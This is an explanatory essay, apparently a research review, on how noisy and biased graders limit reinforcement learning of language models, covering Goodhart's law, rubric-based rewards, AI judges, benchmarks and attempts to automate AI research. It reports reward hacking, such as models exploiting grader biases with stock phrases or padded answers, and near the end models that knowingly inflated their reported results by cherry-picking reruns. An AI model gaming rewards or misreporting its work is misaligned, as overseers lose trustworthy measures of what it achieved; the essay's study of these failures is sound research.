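With a perfect grader, about 200 attempts with each method are enough to make the gap twice its standard error. With a grader whose *J* is 0.2, it takes about 5,000, or 25 times as many. Diochnos (2026), in *Fundamentals for Binary Classification Under Label Noise*, derives the same dependence on *J* for a program learning to sort examples into two classes when some labels are wrong at random.

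Grading errors increase the number of attempts needed even more when success is rare. To distinguish a 2% success rate from a 1% one in the same way, a perfect grader needs about 1,200 attempts with each method. A grader that wrongly passes 40% of bad answers needs about 480,000, because false successes far outnumber real ones.

Rad and colleagues predict a smaller slowdown. In their model, each update is *J* times as effective on average, so training takes 1/*J* times as many updates, or five times as many when *J* is 0.2. The model leaves out the random error in each update. To keep the total random error as small as before, a company would also need groups 1/*J* times as large, which brings the increase in attempts back to a factor of 1/*J*².

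In practice, some models learn well despite random mistakes in their rewards. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) reviews 58 studies of faulty graders. In one, researchers reversed the rewards for 40% of mathematics questions, which gives a *J* of 0.2. A Qwen model still improved from 5% to 72% on a standard test, compared with 76% when all the rewards were correct. But a Llama model's performance collapsed when only 30% were reversed. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) found that reversing up to 30% of the rewards on programming problems lowered a different Qwen model's performance by at most about two percentage points, but that performance dropped sharply at 40%.

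The Qwen results may be too encouraging. In another study that Gupta and Joshi discuss, a Qwen mathematics model gained 21 points from completely random rewards, compared with 29 from correct ones. Researchers disagree about why. The test questions may have been in the model's pretraining data, or the training may have reinforced useful behaviors it already had. Either way, a model can improve in such an experiment without learning much from the grader.

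Gupta and Joshi also collect measured error rates, from which *J* can be calculated. The last two rows of the table are for a weak AI grader that decided whether answers met written criteria. In those rows, a decision counts as an error if it disagrees with that of a panel of stronger models.

| Grader | Good work rejected | Bad work accepted | J | Attempts needed, 1/J² |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules, mathematics | 10.4% | 0% | 0.90 | 1.2 times |
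| Language model, mathematics | 16.2% | 33.6% | 0.50 | 4.0 times |
| Weak AI grader, medical criteria | 6.8% | 10.3% | 0.83 | 1.5 times |
| Weak AI grader, science criteria | 4.4% | 19.8% | 0.76 | 1.7 times |

If all these mistakes were random, a company could make up for them with at most about four times as many attempts. But many graders repeat the same mistakes.

### Bias that a model can exploit

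If a company averages *n* independent gradings of the same work, the expected squared error of the average is

bias² + variance / n

More gradings reduce the variance term but not the bias. A bias that adds the same amount to every score is harmless, because GRPO only compares answers with one another. But a bias towards something the model can produce more of, such as long answers or a confident tone, changes what the model learns.

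Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which researchers made a grader pass any answer containing the word "python". The model trained with it ended at 0.6% accuracy on simple arithmetic tasks, compared with 85.6% for a model trained with a sound grader. In another study, a language model used as the grader tended to approve any answer that began like careful reasoning. The model being trained learned to exploit this, and 94% of its answers became the phrase "Thought Process:".

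Accuracy measured before training is therefore a poor guide to whether a grader is good enough. In one of the reviewed studies, graders that were right 81% of the time or less left the model worse than before training, while graders that were right at least 92% of the time improved it. If good and bad answers were equally common, 81% accuracy would mean a *J* of about 0.6, and random mistakes at that rate should only have slowed training.

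A flaw does this much damage only if the model can find it and use it repeatedly. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) studied programming tests that let some wrong programs through. The share of rewards that went to wrong programs did not grow during training, and performance on other problems held up. But more capable models can probably find more flaws, since a model has to stumble on an exploit before training can reinforce it. Another team planted eight biases in AI graders, and the models in training found six of them after 68 to 478 updates.

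### Goodhart's law and over-optimisation

Goodhart's law holds that "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this effect in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Because human judgements are expensive, they used a large AI grader in place of human judges. They trained smaller graders to imitate it, optimised language models to score well with the smaller graders, and checked the results with the large one.

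Quality by the original grader's standard first rose and then fell. When the language model wrote many answers and the imitation picked the best, the gain in quality closely followed

R = d(α − βd)

where *d* measures how far the optimisation has moved the model's output from where it started, and α and β depend on the imitation grader. Quality peaks at *d* = α/2β, and at twice that distance the whole gain is gone. Gao and colleagues fitted this formula using up to 1,000 answers per question, and it correctly predicted what happened with up to 60,000. For reinforcement learning the formula was *R* = *d*(α − β log *d*), which also rises and then falls.

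Ordinary noise can't easily explain the fall. If a score is true quality plus independent noise, and both follow a bell curve, each extra point of score brings on average

Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise))

points of quality. With equal variances, half of any improvement in the score is real. The gain is disappointing, but quality never goes down. The fall therefore suggests that optimisation was finding answers that the imitation grader overrated.

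Larger imitation graders and more training data raised the peak. A language model five times larger did not over-optimise any sooner. This is mildly reassuring about more capable AI, although both models were tiny by 2026 standards.

Later work has estimated how much more data helps. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

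√(min(log M, K))

where *M* is the number of comparisons used to train the grader and *K*, which equals *d*², is how far the company lets the model move. Once *K* passes about log *M*, more optimisation brings no further improvement and may do harm. Doubling the gain that 1,000 comparisons allow would take 1,000⁴, or a trillion. This result assumes that people choose the comparisons in advance. A company that keeps collecting comparisons of its improved model's answers might do better, but the paper leaves that case for future work.

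The rise and fall also appears when AI graders mark answers against detailed written criteria. In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a model this way on medical questions and used a stronger AI grader to score its answers to a separate set of questions every 20 updates. The stronger grader's score peaked at 31% after about 240 updates and then declined, while the score from the grader used in training kept rising, reaching 72%. On science questions, the stronger grader's score fell by about 22 points from its peak. The stronger grader may also be wrong, but consistently harsh marking would not make its scores fall while the other grader's rose.

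In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a model trained on legal questions earned steadily higher rewards while its accuracy on 320 test questions fell by 43 percentage points. Its answers became longer, with more citations and legal jargon. Graders that reason before giving a score don't reliably prevent this. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that these graders do better than simpler ones in tests before training, but that their advantage shrinks and often reverses once a model trains against them.

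A company can limit the damage by stopping at the peak if it has a better measure of where the peak is. That measure can be slow or expensive because the company needs it only occasionally. Without a better measure, nobody can tell from the rising score when the model has begun to get worse.

### Rewards that are costly, late or disputed

Toner observes that a question can have a definite answer and still be hard to grade. A chemical reaction either produces a certain substance or doesn't, but somebody has to run the experiment to find out. A poem that has to fit given constraints has no single right answer, but it is fairly easy to check whether it meets them. Rewards can be unclear because they are expensive to measure, because they arrive late or because people disagree about what is good. Greater intelligence would help much more with some of these problems than with others.

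An AI grader would help most by making rewards less expensive to obtain. An accountant may need weeks to check a company's books, and an AI that could do it as well in minutes would make that reward much cheaper. Checking work is also often easier than doing it. Toner gives the example of people who can recognise a good logo but couldn't design one. However, the grader has to keep up with the model it grades. Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which an AI grader caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong one's. Some rewards also require physical tests, such as crashing a car or synthesising a chemical, and a more intelligent AI can't make those free.

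When rewards arrive late, intelligence can help by finding early indicators, as with the lithium-ion batteries, but Goodhart's law applies to any proxy used as a reward. For example, a model that predicts whether a new employee will work out, based on a manager's first month with them, may be accurate for ordinary managers. If an AI is trained with that prediction as its reward, it may learn to produce impressive first months even when the employees don't work out.

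Better predictions can resolve only the part of a disagreement that is about facts. Two teachers may argue over which history course to teach because they expect different effects on pupils' reading, and an AI that could reliably predict those effects would end that argument. But if one teacher cares most about national history and the other about teaching pupils to weigh evidence, better predictions won't settle which course is better.

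Sometimes no answer exists for the AI to find. Suppose three equal groups of parents rank courses A, B and C. From best to worst, the first group's ranking is A, B, C, the second's is B, C, A, and the third's is C, A, B. Two-thirds of the parents prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so each course would lose a majority vote to one of the others. An AI might design a fourth course that everyone likes better, or a different course for each group. If the school can teach only one course and no such fourth course exists, people have to decide whose preferences count and how to combine them before anyone can compute a reward.

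Better grading can't make up for choosing the wrong criteria. In one study that Gupta and Joshi review, researchers trained a model using a strong AI grader that scored its answers against written criteria. As training went on, the grader didn't increasingly credit answers that failed to meet the criteria. But when other AI graders compared answers from before and after training without seeing the criteria, they preferred the earlier answers on 78% of the questions.

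## Training and testing AI on tasks that need judgement

AI companies train models on medical advice, fiction and other open-ended work even though no program can score it correctly. They can write down what a good answer should contain, compare answers, or start from an answer they already know is good. Each approach relies on human or AI judgement instead, so the results depend on how good that judgement is.

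### Scoring answers against written criteria

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a model on medical and scientific questions using a separate checklist for each question. A language model wrote each checklist from the question and a reference answer, listing 7 to 20 criteria and labelling each one as essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. For a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient whose blood had become dangerously acidic, an essential criterion was that the answer recommend about 150 milliequivalents over the first four hours. An important one was that it explain why doctors shouldn't correct the whole imbalance at once.

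During training, an AI grader checks each answer against the list, and the reward is

r = Σ w·c / Σ w

where *c* is 1 if the answer meets a criterion and 0 if it doesn't, and *w* is the criterion's weight. Essential criteria had a weight of 1 and important ones 0.7, so an answer that meets two essential criteria but misses an important one scores 2/2.7, or 0.74. In another version, which worked better overall, the grader read the whole list and gave a single rating from 1 to 10.

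Gunjal and colleagues compared several ways of training the same model, using HealthBench, a set of health conversations with criteria that doctors wrote.

| Training method | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Imitating expert answers | 20.4% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with no criteria | 23.9% |
| Rating from 1 to 10, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria an AI wrote without a reference answer | 32.0% |
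| Criteria people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria an AI wrote from a reference answer | 35.9% |

Much of the gain came from the reference answers. Grading with a reference answer but no criteria worked about as well as grading with criteria that an AI wrote without seeing a reference answer, and using both added about four points. The same small model, GPT-4o-mini, graded answers in training and on HealthBench, so some of the improvement may have come from learning what that model scores highly. On a multiple-choice science test, which avoids this problem, criteria improved on a plain rating by at most 7% in relative terms, compared with up to 31% on HealthBench.

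Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, studied how the method fails. Every 25 updates, they asked three stronger models whether the trained model deserved the credit it had just started to get on certain criteria. With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, all three rejected 39% of the new credit on medical questions early in training and 65% by the end. With a stronger grader, the share stayed between 15% and 21%. Both graders made the same kinds of mistakes in similar proportions. They passed answers that met only part of a criterion, assumed an answer had made a point it never stated, or accepted something only loosely related to the criterion.

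A list of criteria can also leave out what matters, as in the earlier study where other AI graders preferred a model's answers from before training. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) reports that 90% of the weight was on criteria that rewarded an answer for containing something. The model learned to write longer answers with more claims, while their accuracy and overall quality fell. It could satisfy a criterion about seeing a doctor by adding a standard disclaimer. Gunjal and colleagues had included pitfalls to discourage bad habits, but leaving them out made no difference to the score, perhaps because a model's mistakes are hard to predict.

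Mahmoud and colleagues also found a low-compute way to tell when to stop training. They show the model the criteria, let it write answers, and measure how likely it would have been to write the same answers without seeing the criteria. This likelihood rises while the model is learning to meet the criteria. In all four of their training runs, it peaked within 100 updates of the point where the stronger models rated the answers highest. The weak grader's scores did not indicate when to stop. However, this check can't detect bad criteria.

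### Comparing answers with one another

People often find it easier to say which of two stories is better than to score either one out of ten. *Tournament Style RL* applies this to training. Researchers collect a small set of reference answers of varying quality and rank them. An AI grader then compares each new answer with every reference answer, and the reward is the share of comparisons the new answer wins. With eight references, an answer that beats six gets 0.75, and a single mistaken comparison changes the reward by only an eighth. Because the references stay the same, scores from early and late in training can be compared directly. The method did clearly better than existing ones on four subjective tasks with two different models, and people who compared the outputs blind also preferred its outputs.

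The fixed references also limit how much the model can improve. Once all the model's answers beat all eight references, every answer gets a reward of 1, so GRPO has no differences to learn from. Researchers then need better references, which may be hard to find if the model already writes better than the people who supplied the old ones.

Comparing the model's answers with one another removes this ceiling. In *Rubric Curriculum RL*, Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) had a frozen copy of a small model judge stories written by the version in training. They started with one criterion, added another every 100 updates and gave the newest one half the weight, so that the target would change before the model learned to exploit it.

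With a fixed list of criteria, the model stopped improving within a few hundred updates, and GPT-5.2 preferred its stories to the original model's in 57.5% of comparisons. With changing criteria, it kept improving past 1,000 updates and reached 73.9%. Human judges also preferred its stories, 70.5% of the time, so the gain wasn't limited to AI graders.

Every group of answers has a best and a worst, even if all of them are bad. *ArenaRL* (2026) gives the best answer in a group a reward of 1 and the worst 0, with the others evenly spaced between them, so a trivial difference can count as much as a large one. *Tournament-GRPO* (2026) warns that the training reward can't show whether the model is getting better, because its answers are judged against others that keep changing too. Researchers need a separate test to measure improvement.

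### Making a known good answer more likely

Some tasks, such as writing proofs in ordinary language, have a good reference answer, but no simple program can tell whether a different answer is just as good. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a method for these tasks called JEPO. The model reads a question and writes out some reasoning. The algorithm then calculates how likely the model would be to write the reference answer after that reasoning, and uses the logarithm of this probability as the reward, so nobody has to grade the model's own answers. The update also trains the model directly to write the reference answer after its reasoning.

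The researchers really want to raise the overall probability of the reference answer, averaged over all the reasoning the model might write. JEPO works with a lower bound on it:

log P(a\* | question) ≥ average of log P(a\* | question, c)

Suppose the model reasons in two ways equally often, and the reference answer has a 20% chance after one and 5% after the other. The answer's overall probability is 12.5%, but the average of the logarithms corresponds to only 10%. Tang and colleagues narrowed this gap by averaging the probabilities from several attempts before taking the logarithm, and the model learned better as a result.

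On mathematics problems with short answers, JEPO did about as well as reinforcement learning with a program that checked the answers. On a harder set, where at least 40% of the problems had answers the program couldn't check, JEPO did slightly better because it could learn from every problem. On written proofs, models trained with JEPO assigned higher probability to reference proofs they hadn't seen than models trained by ordinary imitation did. But Tang and colleagues didn't test whether the models' own proofs were correct.

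JEPO still needs reference answers, so it can't learn directly from problems that nobody has solved. It can also discourage good answers that differ from the reference. If a model finds a new and shorter proof, its reasoning may make the old proof less likely and so get a low reward. The model may also memorise the reference answer without learning how to reach it, because part of the update pushes it towards that answer whatever reasoning came before.

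### When judging is easier than producing

A model can learn from its own comparisons only if it can recognise better work than it usually produces. Motwani and colleagues measure this ability as

V(N) − G

where *G* is the average quality of a single answer and *V(N)* is the average quality of the answer the model picks as the best of *N*. They had small models write several stories for each prompt, compare every pair and pick a winner. GPT-5.2 judged that picking helped even when there were only two stories to choose from. The advantage grew with the number of stories, and it was greater for the larger model.

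A writer has to find a good story among an enormous number of possible ones, while a judge only has to compare the few that have been written. If one in ten of a model's stories is good, a reliable judge picking the best of 16 could raise the success rate from 10% to 81%, which is the chance that at least one of the 16 is good. This doesn't help if the model never writes a good story.

Work is harder to judge when its quality isn't apparent from reading it. A grader needs medical knowledge to check a confident medical claim. One wrong line can ruin a long contract, so reviewing it may take nearly as long as writing it. A plan to enter a new market may look convincing and still fail because of how competitors respond, so judging it well requires forecasting their responses, just as writing it does.

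### How well AI graders agree with experts

The strongest AI graders now agree with experts about as well as experts agree with one another, at least when grading against written criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 with human graders of medical and scientific answers. The models scored between 79.4% and 81.3% on macro-F1, a measure of agreement that weights met and missed criteria equally. Agreement between human graders on similar tests falls in the same range.

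AI graders can differ widely in quality. *RankJudge* (2026) rated them with Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 1,959 and the smaller Gemma 4 31B scored 1,695. With that gap, the stronger grader should win about 82% of head-to-head contests. Most mid-ranked graders did worst on finance, where they had to reason about the numbers in company reports.

These results come from fixed tests, which are a poor guide to how well a grader will work in training. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) points out that measuring agreement about pairs of human-written stories is different from measuring agreement about stories written by a model that is still changing.

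### Whether skill spreads from checkable tasks

Companies would have less need for these methods if training on mathematics and code made models better at everything else. Toner expected some habits to carry over, such as noticing a mistake and starting again, or breaking a problem into parts. Toner's best guess in 2025 was that companies would automatically grade only a small share of useful tasks, but that models trained on those tasks might need only hundreds or thousands of examples in each new area to become excellent at a much wider range of work.

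In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (2025), Maggie Huan and colleagues tested whether gains in mathematics spread to other subjects. They examined more than 20 models that developers had trained further on reasoning, and found that most of those that did well at mathematics had not made similar gains elsewhere. But when the team trained one model only on mathematics, the gains from reinforcement learning carried over well to other subjects, while training the model to imitate worked solutions often made it worse at them. Most of the tests had definite answers, so they provide little evidence about tasks such as giving business advice.

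Tang and colleagues saw a similar effect within mathematics. A model rewarded only for answers a program could check also improved on questions whose answers the program couldn't check. *Reinforcement Learning without Ground-Truth Solutions can Improve LLMs* (2026) suggests extending training to optimisation problems, where a program can score a solution even though nobody knows the best one. This training might improve general reasoning as well as coding.

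Other evidence suggests that skill spreads only partially from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026) cites a study in which training on both checkable problems and questions graded against criteria worked better than training on either alone. If skill spread completely, adding the graded questions would have made little difference. Motwani and colleagues also cite evidence that as companies expanded reinforcement learning on checkable tasks, performance on open-ended tasks fell further behind.

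### Tests on freelance projects and real software

Tests of finished work can show how much AI models have improved. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues introduced the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 paid projects that freelancers had completed in fields such as animation, architecture and data analysis. Half of the projects had taken the freelancer more than 11 hours. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would find its work at least as good as the freelancer's.

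In October 2025, the best agent succeeded on six of the 240 projects, or 2.5%. In November 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, or about 99 projects. Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra each scored about 21%. This is very fast progress on work that no program can grade. However, the projects had clear briefs, and the index excludes jobs that involve dealing with the client or waiting to see results.

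Automatic tests can make AI work look better than it is. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), four maintainers, who decide which changes a software project accepts, reviewed 296 AI-written changes to three open-source projects. Nearly all had passed the projects' automatic tests, but the maintainers would have rejected about half of those that passed, even after METR allowed for inconsistent reviewing. Some of the rejected changes had poor style, while others broke other code or didn't fix the problem.

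To measure the inconsistency, METR mixed in 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted, without revealing who wrote each change. The maintainers accepted only 68% of them. METR therefore counted 68% as a perfect score, so a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. Scores on the automatic tests also rose about ten percentage points a year faster than the maintainers' acceptance rate, but this difference depends heavily on which models METR includes.

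Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* explains that tests from real projects may reject good code because they were written to check one particular change. METR, however, found only one problem out of 27 where maintainers would have accepted a change that failed the tests.

The newest model in METR's study was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from September 2025, and the models had no chance to respond to reviewers' comments. A newer result comes from FrontierCode, a benchmark by the AI company Cognition that also measures whether maintainers would accept a change. Hyrax's *FrontierCode* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.8 came first in June 2026, with 13.4% on the benchmark's hardest tasks. That score doesn't show how often maintainers would accept the model's everyday work. Both results are good reasons to distrust scores based only on automatic tests, but they don't undermine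 the Remote Labor Index, which relies on human judgement.

### Asking good questions in mathematics

Even in mathematics, some important work can't be scored automatically. In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, Ord observes that AI has shown very little sign of asking deep questions, and that nobody has a good benchmark or reward for teaching it to do so.

An AI can't get around this by trying to prove every possible statement. An 80-character line in a 30-character alphabet has about 10¹¹⁸ possible combinations. A machine that tested a million of them every second for 100 trillion years would get through about 3 × 10²⁷. Most combinations are nonsense, but there would still be far too many meaningful ones to test. Mathematicians somehow find important questions without considering all the others. Ord accepts that models may have learned some of this skill from mathematical texts, since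 there is little evidence either way.

An AI grader could score questions for originality, but it may take mathematicians decades to find out whether a question was fruitful. Researchers could instead train a model on mathematics up to a certain date, then use JEPO to make it more likely to produce the questions people asked later. That might teach it to predict what mathematicians will ask, but not to find questions they overlook. Ord points out that Euclid could have understood the key ideas of curved and higher-dimensional geometry in an afternoon, yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years. Training a model on the questions Euclid's immediate successors asked would have done little to lead it to those ideas.

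Patel replies that AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without this ability. That argument is strong for any field with a long list of well-defined problems, because people have already posed those problems. It is much weaker for work such as strategy, where choosing the problem is often a large part of the job.

### When the expert graders may be wrong

Rapid gains on freelance projects don't imply equally rapid gains in strategy or policy. A client can watch an animation and see whether it is good, but a government may need years to find out whether a housing policy worked, and even experts may misjudge it until then.

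Before the CAST trial, many cardiologists would have given high marks to a plan to suppress extra heartbeats after a heart attack. A model trained on their grading criteria, their preferences between answers, or their reference answers could have learned to recommend drugs that more than doubled patients' risk of death.

High agreement between graders doesn't rule out such mistakes. Suppose two experts answer yes-or-no questions independently, and each is right with probability *q*. They agree with probability

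q² + (1 − q)²

If two experts agree 80% of the time and are right more often than not, each must be right about 89% of the time, and a majority vote of three such experts would be right about 96% of the time. But experts who learned the same mistaken theory would also agree, so adding more of them wouldn't help, and an AI grader that matched them perfectly would repeat their error.

Training on expert judgement can bring a model up to the level of good experts, and perhaps somewhat higher by averaging out individual mistakes. Developers need other evidence to correct errors that the experts share. They can check parts of a policy proposal quickly, such as whether its budget adds up or whether its forecasts for the next few months come true. They could also train a model on old decisions while hiding what happened next from the model. But it takes about 200 attempts with each of two approaches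 to distinguish a 60% success rate from a 50% one, and few governments have made that many comparable decisions. The records also don't show what would have happened under the policies that governments rejected.

A model with better reasoning or broader knowledge might give better advice than the experts who grade it. If they marked it down whenever it disagreed with them, training would gradually remove that advantage. If they deferred to it instead, they could not tell a real insight from a persuasive mistake until they saw the outcomes.

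## Whether AI research itself has clear measures of success

An AI company can train a model with a new method and measure the result, while a government may wait years to learn whether a policy worked. If the company's measurements are good enough to serve as rewards, AI could improve at AI research as quickly as it improved at mathematics. It could then look for more accurate graders, earlier indicators of slow outcomes and learning methods that need less data, all of which would help in other fields. If the measurements aren't good enough, unclear rewards will slow AI research too, including the work on these improvements.

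### The case that AI research is easy to score

Patel argues that AI research has many measures of success that a program can check. The main one is pretraining loss, and Patel regards lowering it as the goal of pretraining, not just a proxy. Other measures would work for any kind of AI. Researchers could time how quickly an AI masters a video game it has never seen, count the open mathematics problems it solves, or test whether an AI that has read nothing written after 1700 can work out general relativity.

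Patel also expects real advances to raise scores on many measures at once, because good learning methods are general. For example, companies first developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming problems, and the approach then proved useful in many other fields. A trick that raised only one score would therefore look suspicious.

In the essay that set off this exchange, Patel argues that well-defined problems matter even more in AI research than in mathematics. Because mathematicians mainly want to understand things, a proof of an obscure conjecture has little value to them unless it leads to new ideas. AI companies mainly care whether a method makes training more efficient or models smarter, and they will use one that works even if nobody can explain why. An AI that tries thousands of ideas and borrows techniques from neighbouring fields could be very valuable to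 them.

Patel's example is the transformer. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have invented it two years earlier, since many researchers already knew about attention, its central technique. This is some evidence that a persistent search can find important methods. However, the right combination of known parts is easy to pick out afterwards, and the example doesn't show how many wrong combinations a search would have had to test first.

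### Defining a score that AI can't game

Cindy Wu objected on X that Patel had skipped the hard part, which is defining a score before an AI can improve it. She thinks most of the work of building general AI lies in turning vague concepts into something "you can climb without gaming". This takes data and training environments, and a bad definition is hard to fix later.

Patel replies that good measures of general progress already exist, and repeats that machine-learning researchers can improve the data without being experts in other fields.

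Patel's measures are less complete than this reply suggests. Pretraining loss is hard to game, but it doesn't measure the gains from reinforcement learning. Speed at learning new games is a good test only while nobody trains for it. A company that trained a model on thousands of similar games could raise the score without making the model any quicker at learning a job, which is another case of Goodhart's law. If every current AI would fail the test on general relativity, its results can't show researchers which of two methods is better.

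Using many measures at once helps rule out lucky results. If a useless change has an even chance of raising each of ten unrelated scores, it will raise all ten only once in 1,024 tries on average. An AI that tests 10,000 useless changes will still find about ten that pass, but researchers can weed these out by testing them again on new data. Retesting doesn't remove a bias that all ten measures share. If every test takes less than an hour, a method that makes models better at short tasks and worse at month-long projects could pass every time.

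The abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure as they improve, according to Kinniment and colleagues. Some scores are expensive because a company has to train a model before it can measure the loss. Tests on small models are cheaper but can mislead.

In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, says that a software intelligence explosion would need AI to keep finding large improvements for a long time. He thinks this is possible, but that the evidence is too weak to consider it likely in the next three years. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project, which wrote AI 2027, thinks it is more likely than not. He expects that weaknesses such as AI's need for so much data will disappear quickly once research speeds up. Better scoring alone wouldn't settle this disagreement, because it would help AI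 recognise improvements but there might not be enough of them left to find.

### Choosing experiments when the goal is fixed

Some of the best evidence for Patel's view comes from *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026), which tests research judgement, the skill of choosing experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight new AI research tasks and kept them secret so that no model could have seen the answers. A sample task, which they published but didn't use, is to pick 500 million tokens from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web text in nine languages, so that a small model trained on them predicts good-quality text as well as possible.

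The AI being tested only proposed experiments and interpreted the results. A second agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, wrote the code and ran it. Each attempt could use up to 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip, within five days. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each task, who worked with the same coding agent and the same limits. They took the best human attempt at each task as the standard and calculated

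efficiency = compute the expert needed / compute the AI needed

for the two to reach the same score. If the expert took 40 hours to reach a score that the AI reached in 20, the AI's efficiency is 2.

Claude Opus 5.5 had an average efficiency of 2.3, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.15 to 4.37. Its attempts cost an average of $282 each, including chip time, compared with $9,123 for the experts. The efficiency of the leading models doubled every 14 months before December 2025 and has doubled about every three months since.

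The quality of the models' final results hasn't accelerated in the same way. Measured against the experts' results, it has doubled about every 14.6 months throughout. The two trends can differ because progress on a task usually slows over time. Suppose an expert makes 95% of the improvement in the first 20 hours and the last 5% in the next 20. An AI that takes 40 hours to reach the 95% mark has an efficiency of 0.5. A successor that matches the expert's final score in 40 hours has an efficiency of 1, so a slightly better result doubles the measured efficiency.

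The saving would still help a company that is short of compute. Jaffe and Sherburn added their trend to Cunningham and colleagues' model of when AI progress would sustain its own acceleration. If AI directed all the experiments and the trend carried over to real AI research, progress would sustain its own acceleration for most of the values that Cunningham and colleagues consider plausible. If a third of research spending still went to people, it would do so for at most half of those values.

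Whether the trend carries over depends partly on how much the models relied on clear scores. Jaffe and Sherburn designed the tasks to be easy to score, usually in under ten minutes. They then hid the scoring method on four of them. The efficiency of Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54, and that of the older Opus 4.5 fell from 0.14 to 0.057. With only four tasks, neither fall was statistically significant. The comparison also put the models at a disadvantage, because the experts could see their own scores.

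In almost all of these runs, the models built their own measures, as Wu describes. Opus 5.0 often used public data that matched its guess about the hidden test. Opus 4.5 mostly tested on training data it had set aside, and those scores often predicted the real score poorly. Opus 5.0, the newer model, was better at building measures but lost about as much of its efficiency as Opus 4.5, so there is no sign yet that this loss is shrinking.

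Models were also worse than the experts at recognising when a better score was due to luck. In the best human attempts, the experts first measured how much the score varied between identical runs, and later ignored any single improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check whether the result was luck.

An AI that could predict the results of experiments would need to run fewer of them. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the scores of 1,173 experiments from written descriptions and the results of earlier ones. The best models' errors were about halfway between the error from guessing that the score wouldn't change and the minimum error that random variation allows. If the current trend continues, models won't close 90% of that gap until late 2030.

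Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI judge how original 540 of the models' final submissions were. Most tuned a known method or combined several, and a few changed one substantially. None introduced a new component, but neither did any of the experts' submissions. Forty hours of computing may be too little for anyone to invent something and make it work, so a test of invention needs a larger budget.

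### Finding a new training method

*Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test that Epoch AI ran with a larger budget. Epoch AI gave 3,000 hours of chip time each to GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 and asked them to invent a method for training a model after pretraining, which had to beat a strong existing method. It compared the results with self-distillation policy optimisation (SDPO), a recent method developed by human researchers in which a model learns from its own mistakes. The two models hadn't seen the SDPO paper and had no internet access.

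On a generous reading, GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of SDPO's improvement. But it made training much slower, and it seems to be copied from methods the model had already learned. When Epoch AI compared scores at similar training times and excluded gains due to luck, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance at all.

Both models' write-ups overstated their results, because the models had repeated nearly identical training runs and kept the best scores. Their transcripts show that they knew this would inflate the results, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Keeping the best score can inflate a result even when the score itself is accurate. If the scores of identical runs follow a bell curve, the best of 20 is on average 1.9 standard deviations above the mean. A company can guard against this by rerunning each winning method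 itself, but that takes more compute, and somebody still has to check whether the method is new.

Having the right idea wasn't enough either. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 came out while Epoch AI was finishing the study, and their training data probably included SDPO. Astra got the highest score of any model by rebuilding part of SDPO, without crediting a source, but still did worse than the original SDPO. Fable 5.1 also tried to rebuild it but stopped after several failed experiments.

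The test sets a high standard because SDPO is a published success, and human teams whose ideas fail usually don't publish them. These models couldn't match one good human discovery, but they might still do as well as a typical team given the same chips. One method is also too small a sample to measure how often AI can invent something useful.

### Research without a given score

In both of those tests, people had already decided what counted as success. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) left that decision to the agents. They took the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, but were not yet public. One question was about the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a model that works on tables no longer resemble the data it is suited to.

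For each of the two questions, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on AI models, and additional chip time for experiments. The researchers who wrote the original papers then graded the agents' papers on the conference's six-point scale, giving one a 2 and the other a 1, both clear rejections.

The agents did all the engineering without help, including running hundreds of experiments and repairing rented machines that kept crashing. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the researchers' own early ideas. But they gave up on the most ambitious ones after small tests, often on hand-picked or artificial data, and treated the failures as findings. One agent had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. Both agents finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

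The agents also made poor use of criticism. Each could ask a separate AI reviewer to judge its drafts, and in fifteen rounds of review it never recommended acceptance. The reviewer raised many of the faults that the human experts later found, but mixed them with minor complaints. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims, and never started again with a different approach. When a more lenient outside reviewing tool recommended accepting early drafts, both agents gave its recommendations too much weight.

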